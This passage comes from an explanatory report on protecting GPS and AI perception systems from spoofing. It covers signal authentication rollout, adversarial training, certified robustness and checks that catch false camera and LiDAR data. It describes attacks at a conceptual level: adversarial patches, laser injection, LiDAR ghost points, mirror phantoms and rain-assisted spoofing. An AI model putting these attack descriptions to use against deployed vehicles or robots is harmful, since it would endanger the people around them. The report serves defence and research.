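|---|---|---|
| OSNMA | Anyone with a compatible receiver | Operational since July 2025 |
| Galileo signal authentication | Anyone with a compatible receiver | First live position fix in September 2026, validation due in 2027 |
| Chimera for GPS | Civil users, if adopted | Experimental, with no operational service |
| M-code, the newer military GPS signal | US and allied forces | In service, with most receivers still to be replaced |

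Europe may authenticate GPS messages before the US does, because EUSPA plans to extend OSNMA to cover them, according to the European GNSS Service Centre.

### Why late protection is slow

The most obvious obstacle to hardening a system late is the equipment already installed. By Lawrence's count, more than 179,000 aircraft carry receivers for WAAS, the American system that corrects GPS for aviation. The FAA lists authentication of WAAS data as future work but gives no date. When authentication is introduced, each of those receivers will need to be updated or replaced before it can check the data.

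Upgrades can be slow even when one organization controls the whole system. The US military controls both its GPS satellites and its receivers, and it launched the first satellite to carry M-code, a secure military signal, in 2005. Full deployment of the receivers has slipped to 2049 or later, according to SatNews' *GAO Report Finds Full Deployment of Secure Military GPS Receivers Delayed* (2026). The Space Force awarded contracts worth $552 million for a smaller generation of receivers in 2020, with first deliveries due in 2026 (Breaking Defense, 2026). RNTF, a foundation that campaigns for more resilient navigation, argues in *GAO Dings DOD on PNT Leadership... Again* (2026) that poor coordination adds to the delay.

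The need to stay compatible with existing receivers limits what designers can add. OSNMA was relatively easy to introduce because Galileo's message had spare fields, and ESA's *Galileo vs. spoofing* notes that many receivers need only new software. Without those fields, designers would have had to either add a new signal or make a change that broke existing receivers.

Certification also takes years. The US announced a third civil GPS frequency in January 1999, and in April 2026 the FAA was still working out how to declare it healthy for use. American and European standards bodies expected to finish a joint standard in 2026 for receivers that use several frequencies and satellite systems. Ships face a similar wait, since using OSNMA for navigation depends on a ruling by the International Maritime Organization. Some of this slowness is deliberate, because a receiver that wrongly rejects a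 true signal during a landing is also dangerous.

The costs and benefits also fall on different parties. The Volpe Center warned in 2001 that backups would be expensive for both government and users, and how to fund them is still unresolved. Airlines want governments to keep ground-based aids until there are robust alternatives. The FAA says that most of its beacons are more than 30 years old and becoming unsustainable, and it has no contract to replace many of them. It also lacks equipment to detect interference in real time, and its officials told GAO that budget constraints were a key reason. Satellite operators have little reason to add authentication while few receivers can use it, and receiver manufacturers have little reason to support a signal that does not exist. The EU avoided this problem with tachographs by making authentication compulsory, which is especially important there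 because drivers may want to falsify the record.

### How far AI perception and speech have spread

AI that sees and listens is at an earlier stage, and dependence on it varies widely between services. It is most advanced in driverless taxis. Waymo, the largest American operator, reported 15 million rides in 2025 and more than 400,000 a week in February 2026. These cars have no driver to notice a false obstacle, but passengers can still travel another way if the service stops.

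Zipline, which delivers medical supplies and other goods by drone, passed two million deliveries in January 2026. Some of its drones use microphones to detect other aircraft, and the FAA has let the company fly beyond the sight of its operators since 2023. Utilities photograph power lines from drones and use models to find damaged parts. When a model makes an error, a person usually has time to correct it, unless the utility has stopped sending people to inspect the lines.

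AI mostly assists the people who handle emergency calls. A randomised trial in Copenhagen, published in 2021, tested software that listened to calls and alerted the dispatcher to a possible cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognised 93% of cases with the alerts and 91% without them, a difference that chance could explain. By August 2025, more than a dozen US emergency centres were using a voice agent from Aurelian to answer their non-emergency lines. The agent has to recognise a real emergency and pass the caller to a person, so a misheard call could delay help.

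Air traffic control has been more cautious. Britain's NATS began a trial at Heathrow in 2019 in which software analysed camera images to tell controllers when a landed aircraft had left the runway. Controllers remain responsible for clearances. But GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* warns that because the text links already in use lack strong authentication, someone could send a pilot a fraudulent cancellation of a clearance. A speech or language model that acted on such messages would be vulnerable to the same attack.

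These examples look more like GPS in the mid-1990s than GPS today. In most of them, people or older procedures can still take over, and few enough systems are installed that they can be changed.

### The case for waiting

One serious argument against hardening early is that the threat may differ from what designers expect. Five years ago a regulator might well have required cars to resist stickers that hide stop signs, the most publicized attack at the time. Tests on commercial cars now suggest that false signs deserve at least as much attention. A standard written then could have fixed the wrong defence in place for a decade, and manufacturers could have obtained certification for cars that were still vulnerable to false signs.

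A hasty remedy can also add new faults. Martin (2026), in *U.S. Space-Based Positioning, Navigation and Timing (PNT) Policy Update*, writes of backup navigation that "GPS + Bad CPNT Makes Things Worse", where CPNT means complementary sources of position and time. A crew with an unreliable second source has to question that source as well as GPS.

The strongest objection to hardening a system first is that people lose its benefits while they wait. Civil GPS began as a response to a disaster, and it has since given small airports precise approaches they could not otherwise afford. The US has 4,985 published approaches based on WAAS, which improves GPS accuracy, and 1,290 basic approaches that use a ground-based landing system. If the government had withheld the open signal until it could authenticate it, aviation would have gone without these benefits for decades.

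The case for early hardening depends heavily on how long it would take to add the defence later, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a driverless service would prevent 50 serious injuries a year, and a hardening requirement delays it by two years. The delay leads to 100 injuries that the service would have prevented. Suppose also that, without the requirement, there is a 2% chance each year of an attack that injures 300 people, until someone retrofits a defence. The expected harm is 0.02 × 300 = 6 injuries a year. If the retrofit takes 5 years, launching without protection leads to 30 expected injuries, and waiting is the worse choice. If it takes 20 years, the figure is 120, and waiting is slightly better.

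### Replaceable parts and staged permission

This suggests treating the parts of a system differently. A company can retrain a detector and send it to a fleet in weeks, so there is little reason to write its defence into a standard. But sensors, wiring, message formats and certified radio links stay in place for many years. The hardware designer, for instance, decides whether a LiDAR can mark its own pulses. Early work should focus on features that are expensive to add later, such as spare capacity, secure updates, raw sensor logs for investigators and a connection for a second sensor. Galileo's reserved fields left room for a defence without committing anyone to a particular one. Similarly, NTS-3 has a signal generator that engineers can reprogram after launch.

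Updates help only if the manufacturer still exists, still supports the product and can get a change approved. Attackers can also try to take over the update channel.

Granting permission in stages answers much of the objection about lost benefits. A regulator can let a service start in a small area, at low speed or with a person ready to take over, and relax these limits as evidence comes in. The public gets some of the benefit early, and the regulator learns which attacks people attempt. However, a low number of attacks in the first stage is weak evidence that a larger service would be safe, because a small service is a less attractive target than one a whole city needs.

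The approach also depends on being able to return to the older system. If a city closes its dispatch desk or an airport removes its landing system, the regulator can no longer suspend the new system without cutting off an essential service. The history of GPS supports acting early on this point. The FAA's 1996 plan would have removed the beacons and landing systems that pilots now use when the satellite signal fails, and keeping them was cheap compared with building a new system.

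## Can a model be trained to resist adversarial inputs, and can its resistance be proved?

The model is the easiest part of a perception system to replace, and researchers have tried to harden it for more than a decade. They have studied adversarial training most. In this method, developers attack a model while training it so that it learns to answer attacked inputs correctly. This makes small pixel changes much less effective, but it gives no guarantee against attacks the developers did not try. Certified robustness provides a guarantee through a mathematical proof that no change to the input within a stated limit can alter the model's output. Much of the disagreement about certification is over whether real attackers stay within that limit.

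### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, θ, to make its average error on the training examples as small as possible. Adversarial training does the same for the worst version of each example that an attacker could make. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, give the usual formula:

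min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

L is the loss, which grows as the network f's answers get worse, and E is the average over the training images x and their labels y. The expression in brackets is the largest loss an imaginary attacker can cause with a change δ no larger than ε. The developer picks the weights that make the average of this worst-case loss as small as possible.

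No formula gives the worst change for a deep network, so the training software has to search for it. In the set-up that Bartoldson and colleagues use, the red, green and blue values of each pixel run from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change every value by up to 8, a limit written as 8/255. For each picture, the software:

1. adds a random change within the limit
2. calculates whether raising or lowering each value would increase the loss, and moves the value by 2 in that direction
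3. pulls any value that has moved by more than 8 back to the limit, which is called projection
4. repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has done them ten times
5. adjusts the weights so that the network does better on the resulting picture.

A value that has already risen by 7 therefore ends up 8 above its original level, not 9. Repeating the step matters because the most damaging direction shifts as the picture changes. Adversarial training originally used a single step, and attackers responded by taking several, as Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) recount in *Position*.

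Most of the extra computation goes into the search. Before the weights change, each of the ten steps runs the picture through the network and calculates gradients back to the picture. An attack step takes somewhat less computation than a training step because it needs no gradients for the weights, and Bartoldson and colleagues put the total at nine times that of ordinary training. Developers of larger models cut this computation. For example, the four main ImageNet models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) were trained on three-step attacks with a limit of 4/255.

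### Accuracy under attack

More than 3,000 papers address adversarial robustness, and many of the defences they propose proved weaker than they first seemed. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, therefore tests image classifiers with a standard set of four white-box and black-box attacks called AutoAttack. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks that are more effective than AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the leaderboard's best models as of July 2026. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger ones in 1,000 classes.

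| Benchmark | Largest change per value | Most robust model, clean images | Same model under attack | Best ordinary model, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

An ordinary model scores close to zero under these attacks, so the improvement is large. But on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, an attacker can still make the most robust model misclassify about a fifth of the images it would otherwise get right. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

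Robust models are also less accurate on normal inputs. Bunzel compared 184 of them with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture, and only two did better on clean images, by 0.4 percentage points each. The average loss was 8.5 points on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, though most of the CIFAR-100 comparisons used a similar architecture rather than the same one. The loss has shrunk over time. The average robust ImageNet model scored 62.6% on clean images in 2019 and 77.4% in 2024. Theorists disagree on whether better training could eliminate the trade-off.

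This trade-off is a serious obstacle for manufacturers because attacks are rare. If one road sign in 10,000 carries an attack, a model that is 8.5 points less accurate on clean signs would misread about 850 more of them for every attacked sign it might read correctly. The real loss would probably be smaller, since traffic signs are easier to tell apart than ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but it would have to be tiny for the model to make fewer errors overall. A larger loss could be justified if an attacked sign is far more likely to cause a crash than an ordinary misreading.

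### Would more computing power solve it?

Bartoldson and colleagues trained more than 200 combinations of models and datasets to find out how robustness grows with scale. They fitted the results to a formula of the kind developers use to plan language models:

loss = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

N is the number of weights in the model, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants the team estimated from its experiments. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, while E (here a constant, not an average) stays the same. Because CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, the team used image generators to produce as many as 300 million more, and found that better generators also lowered E.

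The formula suggested that earlier record-holding models were too large and had been trained on too few images. A model less than a third the size of the previous record holder, trained with the same computing budget, scored about one point higher. A larger run then reached 73.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, about three points above the earlier record.

It also predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, however much computing power developers use. To find out why, the team showed people the 2,629 attacked test pictures, out of 10,000, that its best model had mislabelled. People labelled about 64% of these correctly. If they would also have labelled the other 7,371 correctly, their overall score would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. In 727 of the pictures, the attack had apparently altered the object so much that the picture no longer clearly matched its label,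 and some clearly showed something else.

The human figure is rough because there were only three participants, all members of the research team, and the attack targeted the model's weaknesses rather than theirs. But the model still trails people when the faulty pictures are excluded, scoring 79.5% to their 96.5%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that closing this 17-point gap by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of 2024. That estimate assumes the training method stays the same, and a better method could require less computation.

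A model that matched people's scores would not necessarily see as they do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, which covers 21 robust ImageNet models, makes this argument.

### Detectors and speech recognisers

A car needs to find objects as well as name them, and detection has proved harder to protect than classification. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares RobustDet, a detector that applies different weights depending on whether an image appears clean or attacked, with two detectors that use adversarial training alone. RobustDet did best on both kinds of image, but it scored at least 20 points lower on attacked images than on clean ones, on a 100-point scale that covers both finding and labelling objects. Shared tests for detectors are fairly new. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) introduced a tool that runs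 the same pixel attacks on most well-known designs.

*Beyond Waveform Robustness*, by Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), tested speech recognisers trained to withstand added noise. Its attack alters an internal representation of the speech and then synthesises new audio from it, which raised the word error rate 36.2 points more than the best earlier attack. Some newer defences avoid retraining. *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, by Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), describes one that randomly varies the numerical precision at which a recogniser runs, making it harder to calculate an attack that works every time.

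### Why resistance does not carry over

Adversarial training prepares a model for the changes that its inner loop can produce, which do not include stickers. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels covers about 2% of a 224 by 224 image, but an attacker can change each value inside it by up to 255 levels, while a typical ImageNet defence trains on changes of at most 4. Projected light can brighten or tint a large area by far more than 4 levels. LiDAR data consist of points instead of pixels, so a limit on brightness cannot describe an attack that adds or removes points.

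*SABER* (2025) tested whether training on pixel attacks protects a driving model against adversarial 3D objects. The model builds a bird's-eye view of the surroundings from camera images. *SABER* retrained it with two passes over data in which one example in ten carried a pixel attack of up to 8/255, then inserted a specially shaped and coloured 3D object into the scenes. Detection still got much worse, even though the object had been designed against the unprotected version of the model. This light training was not enough, but longer training might have done better.

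Developers can include adversarial patches in the inner loop of adversarial training, but they have to foresee each kind of attack, run a separate search for each, and hope that training against one does not weaken the defence against another. An attacker needs to find only one kind they left out. Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) note in *CertMask* that patch defences without a proof often fail against stronger or adaptive attackers.

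### Randomised smoothing

One way to prove that a model resists an attack is to calculate the lowest and highest value that each part of the network could take if every pixel changed by any amount within a set limit. If the lowest possible score for "stop sign" is still above the highest possible score for every other label, no permitted change can alter the answer. But these ranges widen from layer to layer, and the method needs special training and a lot of memory. According to Cullen and colleagues, this makes it infeasible for complex models.

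Randomised smoothing works with almost any model because it treats the model as a black box. The software makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each and lets the model label them all. The label with the most votes is the answer. If the winning label would get a share p of the votes, and the noise has standard deviation σ, then no change with a Euclidean length below

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

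can alter the winner. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, 99% of normally distributed values lie less than 2.33 standard deviations above the average, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. At p = 0.9 it falls to 0.64, and at p = 0.5 to zero.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the input. If 99% of the cloud is labelled "stop sign", the worst arrangement for the defender is a flat boundary 2.33 standard deviations (σ) from the cloud's centre, with every copy beyond it labelled as something else. Shifting the input shifts the whole cloud, so the attacker has to move the input 2.33σ, placing the cloud's centre on the boundary, to bring the vote down to a tie.

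Computing p exactly would take infinitely many votes, so the software estimates it from a sample. In the usual procedure, 100 noisy copies identify the likely winner, and 10,000 new ones give a lower bound on its share of the vote, with at most a 0.1% chance that the bound is too high. If the bound is not above one half, the system abstains. Even if all 10,000 votes agree, the bound is only about 0.9993, so the radius is at most about 3.2σ.

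More noise gives a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise. Many systems therefore clean each copy with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, before classifying it. The cleaning introduces errors, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier trained on the most misleading of these errors. It labelled 79% of ImageNet images correctly when there was no attack. It gave a correct label with a guarantee for 74% of images at a radius of 0.5, 64% at 1.0 and, with more noise, 29% at 3.0. These figures come from a sample of 100 images, so the 74% could easily be off by eight or nine points.

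The radii are also smaller than they sound, and a guarantee like this covers faint changes to a digital image but not a sticker. On the usual scale, where each colour value runs from 0 to 1, turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of √3, or about 1.73, which a radius of 1.16 does not cover. If the attacker spreads a change of 1.16 evenly over the roughly 150,000 values of an ImageNet picture, each value moves by less than 1/255.

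Certifying one image requires running both the diffusion model and the classifier about 10,000 times. At 30 camera frames a second, that would be about 300,000 runs of each model every second. The runs are independent, so a data centre could divide them among many processors, but a car has far fewer. A system can use fewer runs if it needs only a classification, without a certified radius.

### Masks against stickers

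Patches need a different kind of proof. *PatchCleanser* (2021) covers parts of the picture with blank masks, because a patch that is fully covered can do no harm. The defender assumes a maximum patch size but doesn't know where the patch is, so the masks must be large enough and close enough together for at least one to cover the whole patch wherever it lies. According to *PatchCURE* (2023), if the patch is p pixels wide and neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, each mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide. For a 32-pixel patch and a spacing of 33 pixels, each mask must be at least 64 pixels wide, and six rows of six masks are enough for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

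The software first labels 36 copies of the picture, each with a different mask. If all the labels agree, it returns that label. Otherwise, it takes each copy whose label differs from the majority's and adds every mask in turn as a second mask. If one of these copies keeps its label under every second mask, the software returns that label. If none does, it returns the majority label.

The guarantee holds for any picture whose clean version the model labels correctly under every pair of masks:

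- One first mask covers the patch. What remains visible is part of the clean picture, so this copy gets the right label, and it keeps that label whatever second mask the software adds.
- A copy with a wrong label must still show some of the patch. One of the second masks covers the patch, the label changes back to the right one, and the software rejects the copy.

So the right label is the only one that survives both rounds, whatever the patch looks like. If all 36 first-round labels agree, they must be right, because one of them comes from the copy in which the patch is hidden.

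In tests by Lyu and colleagues on ImageNet, this method certified 62.1% of images against a square patch covering 2% of the picture. Accuracy on clean images was 83.9%, less than a percentage point below the undefended model. Patch certification therefore reduces clean accuracy far less than adversarial training does, but it takes more computing. With 36 masks, the software labels 36 masked copies of each image if the labels agree, and up to 1,296 if they do not.

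Lyu and colleagues propose replacing the second round with more masks in the first. They place the masks so that exactly six cover each possible patch. If the labels differ and one label has exactly six votes, the software returns that label. Otherwise, it returns the majority label. They report certified accuracy of 75.5% against the same 2% patch. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of masks, but by their formula this setting needs 1,176 masks.

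The voting rule appears to have a gap, however. A seventh mask that hides most of the patch may also restore the right label. That label then has seven votes instead of six, so the software falls back on the majority label, which the attacker may control. PatchCleanser's second round handles such cases, so its lower figure is safer to rely on.

Until recently, mask certificates were also of limited use outside the laboratory. Researchers can calculate that a clean test image would survive any patch, but a picture taken on the road may already contain one. If that patch has changed the model's answer, the masked and unmasked labels disagree, and the system cannot issue a certificate even when it recovers the right label. In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) get round this by applying up to four masks at once and treating clean and patched inputs differently. They reached a certified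 accuracy of 35.1% on ImageNet pictures with a 16-pixel patch. Their earlier *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) sets the easier goal of guaranteeing a warning when a patch has caused an error, which may be enough for a car that can hand over to a driver.

### Guarantees beyond image labels

Certification has spread to other tasks, mostly with narrower guarantees. *ObjectSeeker* (2022) protects detectors against patches that hide objects. It blanks out the part of the picture on one side of a vertical or horizontal line, runs the detector on what is left, and repeats this for many lines. Some of these masks remove the whole patch, so the detector can find the object, and a final step removes duplicate boxes. The proof applies only to certain objects. Certified defences against hiding also do little against patches that make a detector report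 signs or obstacles that aren't there, which may be the greater danger on the road.

*COMMIT* (2024) extends smoothing to models that combine a camera with LiDAR. It certifies them against physical changes such as rotation and reports a 53% gain in certified robustness over single-sensor models. Rotation changes the scene rather than forging a signal, so the result is little evidence that these models resist injected LiDAR points.

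In *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) certified a model that recognises a small set of spoken keywords. For about 92% of clips, the model's answer was correct and guaranteed to stay the same under changes up to some size. At the highest noise level they tried, the guarantee typically covered changes up to 66 decibels below the speech, or about 1/2,000 of its amplitude, which is too quiet to hear if someone speaks at 60 decibels. For a typical clip, all 10,000 noisy copies got the same label, so the guarantee was the largest that this number of copies can prove. The model might therefore have withstood more noise than they tested.

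Park and colleagues also found that audio certificates are easy to misread. Engineers can add the noise to the sound wave or to a spectrum calculated from it, and a radius for one cannot be converted into a radius for the other. Software that clips or rescales the sound after adding the noise changes what the model receives, in some tests by more than 200 times the size of the noise. The proof still holds, but it then applies to the model and the rescaling together.

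A speech recognizer doesn't choose a full transcript from a fixed list of labels, so there is no set of labels to vote on. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) turns the problem into a yes-or-no question of whether the transcript is close enough to a given sentence. If the answer is "yes" for most noisy copies of the audio, the usual formula gives a radius within which that majority holds. But a transcript can be close to the given sentence and still omit the word "not", so how closeness is measured matters as much as the radius.

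### Is a certificate worth having?

The case for certification is that researchers have repeatedly broken other published defences. A proof prevents this for the attacks it covers. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which certifies models that give a picture several labels at once, notes that future adaptive attacks cannot undo such a guarantee. Even an attacker who knows everything about the defence cannot find a patch of the permitted size that works on a certified picture.

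Cullen and colleagues reply that a certificate proves only that a model's answer is stable, and a stable answer can still be wrong. A model that gave every picture the same label, with 75% of the votes, would receive a certificate for every input and be useless. An attacked picture can also receive one if the attacker pushes it far enough into the region of the wrong label. In the laboratory, researchers know the correct labels and count only certificates for correct answers, but a deployed system has no correct labels to check against. Certificates can also help an attacker, because the radius shows where not to search. Cullen and colleagues therefore advise developers to show certificates only to people they trust.

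Cullen and colleagues' most damaging point for systems with sensors is that the mathematical limits do not match physical attacks. Rotating a sign slightly changes nearly every pixel, so the change has a large Euclidean length even though a person would hardly notice it. A guarantee for one measure of size also shrinks when the attacker uses another, as with the radius of 1.16 that covers less than one brightness level per value. Cullen and colleagues accept that a partial guarantee can still improve security, but they fear that users will mistake it for full protection and neglect other measures, a result they call "security theater".

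These criticisms are strong against Euclidean radii for cameras, because few physical attacks are faint enough to fall within them. They are weaker for uploaded audio files, where an attacker can make small digital changes and has a reason to keep them inaudible. Patch certificates come closest to matching a physical limit on the attacker, because a sticker that covers 2% of a sign covers about 2% of a picture cropped to that sign, at any distance.

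If the attacker uses two stickers, defending against them by the same method requires up to four masks at a time. With 36 masks, there are 630 ways to choose two and 58,905 ways to choose four, and each extra mask hides more of the sign. Masking part of the picture also does not remove infrared light on the whole sign or a scratch on the lens, because neither is a patch.

The software that issues certificates can also be wrong. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) reports errors in the design and code of earlier certifiers, found during work on a certifier whose correctness a computer could check. A buyer who relies on a certificate should therefore ask for the proof and code behind it, as well as the size and number of patches it assumes.

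## Can false camera and LiDAR data be caught before the system acts on it?

Certified defences cover only changes of a stated size or shape, which excludes most laser attacks and false LiDAR points. Input validation, which checks or cleans data before the system acts on it, does not require the change to have a stated size or shape. It relies on signs that the data are false, such as laser light seeming to pass through a car.

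A check has to work quickly. *PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) found that a false detection took 208 milliseconds to reach the controls in the driving software Apollo. A check must also rarely be wrong, because a car that discards true data may miss a pedestrian.

### Filters and image cleaning

The simplest checks look for patterns that ordinary scenes rarely contain. *Blinded by the Beam* (Solanki, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) studied lasers that leave bright streaks or green circular patterns in a camera image. Basic image filters and colour analysis can find the obvious patterns, but finding subtler ones also requires checking their geometry. The team's detector combines statistical and geometric features, and was over 90% accurate in real time on a compact computer.

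Accuracy counts missed attacks and false alarms together. If half the test images were clean, 90% accuracy could mean a false-alarm rate anywhere from zero to 20%. At ten images a second, a rate of just 1% would mean a false alarm every ten seconds on average.

A system can also clean the image by removing the suspicious part so that the model can keep working. *CertVLA* (2026) defends robots against visible adversarial patches in their camera images. In a physical test, a patch cut one robot model's success rate from 90% to 40%, and the defence raised it to 60%. The same model succeeded in 94.5% of simulated trials, but those used adversarial textures instead of a patch, which may explain part of the gap.

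### Continuity over time

Real objects move smoothly. If a car shifts two metres sideways between frames a tenth of a second apart, it would have to be moving sideways at 45 mph, so the data are probably wrong. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) introduced this kind of test for LiDAR. The software predicts how each object will move and raises an alarm if a detected object has no credible path. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (2024) points out that the test may work less well on objects that hardly move, such as a fake parked car.

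Xu and colleagues check continuity in camera images. To test a reported obstacle, their software:

1. picks out distinctive points in each image, mostly corners and edges
2. matches the points across successive images and calculates their positions in three dimensions
3. takes the points inside the obstacle's box and gives them the distance that the detector reported
4. predicts where those points should appear in the image, and raises an alarm if the average error is too large.

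This works because nearby things shift more in the image than distant ones as a car moves. Suppose a point appears 100 pixels from the centre of the image and the car drives one metre straight ahead. The point moves out to 111 pixels if it is 10 metres away, but only to 102 if it is on a kerb 50 metres away. So if false data places an obstacle at 10 metres where the image actually shows the kerb, the point will be 9 pixels closer to the centre than expected.

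When an obstacle disappears from the system's detections, the software predicts where its bounding box should be. If the object's LiDAR points are still there and move as expected, the object is probably still there.

The check took 55 to 75 milliseconds without a graphics processor and caught every simulated attack. But Xu and colleagues wrote the false values directly into Apollo's messages, so most of their tests did not involve a physical attack. In the one physical test, a small robot drove indoors towards printed stop signs at one metre a second. The check caught all the altered signs and raised no alarm for normal ones. This test involved far too little driving to estimate a false-alarm rate.

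### LiDAR shadows and mirrors

A solid object blocks laser light, so the point cloud should contain an empty region behind it. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) found that leading detectors did not check for this region. When an attacker moved the sparse points of a distant or half-hidden car to just in front of the autonomous vehicle, the detectors still identified them as a car.

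Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020), in *Shadow-Catcher*, turned the empty region into a test. They first examined 120 scenes from KITTI, a public set of drives recorded in Karlsruhe, and found a shadow behind 597 of 607 objects. Their software draws lines from the LiDAR past the edges of a detected object to mark where the shadow should fall. If the LiDAR is at height H and the object has height h and distance d, the shadow's length is

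d × h ÷ (H − h).

With a LiDAR two metres above the road, an object 1.5 metres tall and 8 metres away casts a shadow 8 × 1.5 ÷ 0.5 = 24 metres long. The software looks for points within this shadow, up to 20 centimetres above the ground. Real shadows contain some stray points, mostly near the edges, so points close to the object and to the shadow's centre line count for more. If the score is too high, the software treats the object as suspicious. It then examines how the points cluster to tell a ghost from a real object whose shadow an attacker has filled with false points.

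A forged point replaces the true return on the same beam, so a ghost casts a partial shadow. But Hau and colleagues assumed that an attacker could forge at most 200 points, while a two-metre-square patch of road returns an average of 859 points at 5 to 10 metres. Most of the road behind a ghost therefore stays visible. At 10 to 15 metres, a patch that size returns only 288 points, so they limited the check to 10 metres.

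Mirrors defeat this test. A roadside mirror reflects the LiDAR's own pulses to a real object and back, making the object appear to be behind the mirror. *MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) tested two older checks on 191 of these phantoms, and both missed every one. The shadow test could not separate phantoms from real vehicles either.

Their own filter searches each scan for flat, upright surfaces and for points that appear beyond them on the same line of sight. A mirror is opaque, so such points cannot have come straight from an object behind it. The filter also checks brightness, because a phantom looks dark after its light has reflected off the mirror twice. If the mirror reflects 80% of the light each time, only 64% remains. Once a suspicious group of points has persisted, usually for at least four scans, the filter deletes only those points. In simulated drives with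 complete driving software, the car stopped for a phantom in all 20 runs without the filter and in none of the 20 runs with it.

### Fit with the scene

An object's label can also conflict with other evidence in the scene. Something labelled "pedestrian" that is wider than it is tall and keeps up with traffic is probably a car. *FlyTrap* (2025) lists several checks that compare a label with the object's shape, texture, movement or interactions with other road users.

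Another approach is to run several models on the same image and compare their outputs. In a road test reported in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, a car approached a printed adversarial stop sign from 50 metres away. The object detector missed the sign at 25 and 20 metres, but a segmentation model, which outlines each object's pixels, still found it, and this disagreement revealed the attack. The sign's pattern was optimised to fool only the detector, so the test does not show how well the check would work against a sign designed to fool both models.

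The evaluations measure different things, so the rates below cannot be ranked.

| What the check examines | Test data | Attacks caught | False alarms | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser patterns in images | Attacked and clean camera images | Over 90% accuracy | Included in the accuracy figure | Real time |
| Points tracked by camera | Simulated drives and a small indoor robot | All | None in the indoor test | 55–81 ms |
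| LiDAR shadows | 600 KITTI scenes with ghosts added 5–8 metres ahead | 94% of ghosts | 6.9% of real objects | 3–21 ms per object |
| Points behind a mirror | Nine recorded drives past a real mirror | 96.3% of the phantom's points | 483 of 22.9 million other points | 59 ms per scan, plus a wait for suspicious points |

### The cost of false alarms

A vehicle that checks 10 frames a second for false data checks 36,000 an hour. If one frame in 100,000 causes a false alarm, the vehicle has about one false alarm every three hours, and a fleet of 1,000 vehicles has 360 an hour. If each false alarm made a vehicle brake hard, the defence would probably cause more crashes than it prevents.

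Published false alarm rates can be much worse than this. The KITTI scenes that Hau and colleagues examined contain about five objects each. If the shadow test runs ten times a second and wrongly flags 6.9% of objects each time, it produces more than three false alarms a second, although its clustering step may correct some of them.

The usual way to reduce false alarms is to wait for several suspicious frames. If false alarms were independent, two in a row would occur once in 10 billion frames, and the fleet would have one such pair about every 12 days. Waiting for the second frame takes a tenth of a second, during which a car at 30 mph travels 1.3 metres.

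A puddle or shop window that triggers a false alarm in one frame will often trigger another in the next. If half of all false alarms persist from each frame to the next, requiring an alarm in two consecutive frames only cuts the fleet's total from 360 an hour to 180. Requiring five cuts it to about 22, but delays the response by 0.4 seconds, during which a car at 30 mph travels more than 5 metres.

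Waiting for detections in several frames can also let attacks through. A check that catches a ghost in 94% of frames catches it in five frames in a row only 73% of the time. Requiring detections in any three of the five frames raises the catch rate to 99.8%, again assuming that frames are independent.

Bouferroum and colleagues limit the delay by holding back only the suspicious points, about 5% of a scan. In their simulated drives, these points reached the driving software after 0.73 seconds and the rest after 0.13 seconds. At 20 km/h, the car travels about 4 metres in 0.73 seconds. In two of the ten simulated drives at 35 km/h, the phantom appeared in only three scans, too few for the filter to confirm it.

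It also takes a lot of driving to show that a check rarely raises false alarms. The mirror filter deleted nothing in 4,844 simulated scans without an attack, or about eight minutes of data at 10 scans a second. When a test of n independent scans produces no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence), or one in 1,600 here. Showing a rate below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 attack-free scans with no false alarms, or more than eight hours of data. The real requirement is much longer because neighbouring scans are too similar to count as independent.

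### Rain and wet roads

Most of these tests took place in good weather. In *Leveraging Adverse Weather for Enhanced LiDAR Spoofing in Autonomous Driving*, Capraru, Lupu and colleagues describe how rain weakens the checks. A film of water on the road reflects the laser light away from the sensor. In heavy rain, the sensor picks up over 90% fewer points from the road beyond 12 metres, leaving gaps that look like shadows. On wet roads, the shadow test accepted ghosts as real from about 10 metres onwards, however hard it was raining.

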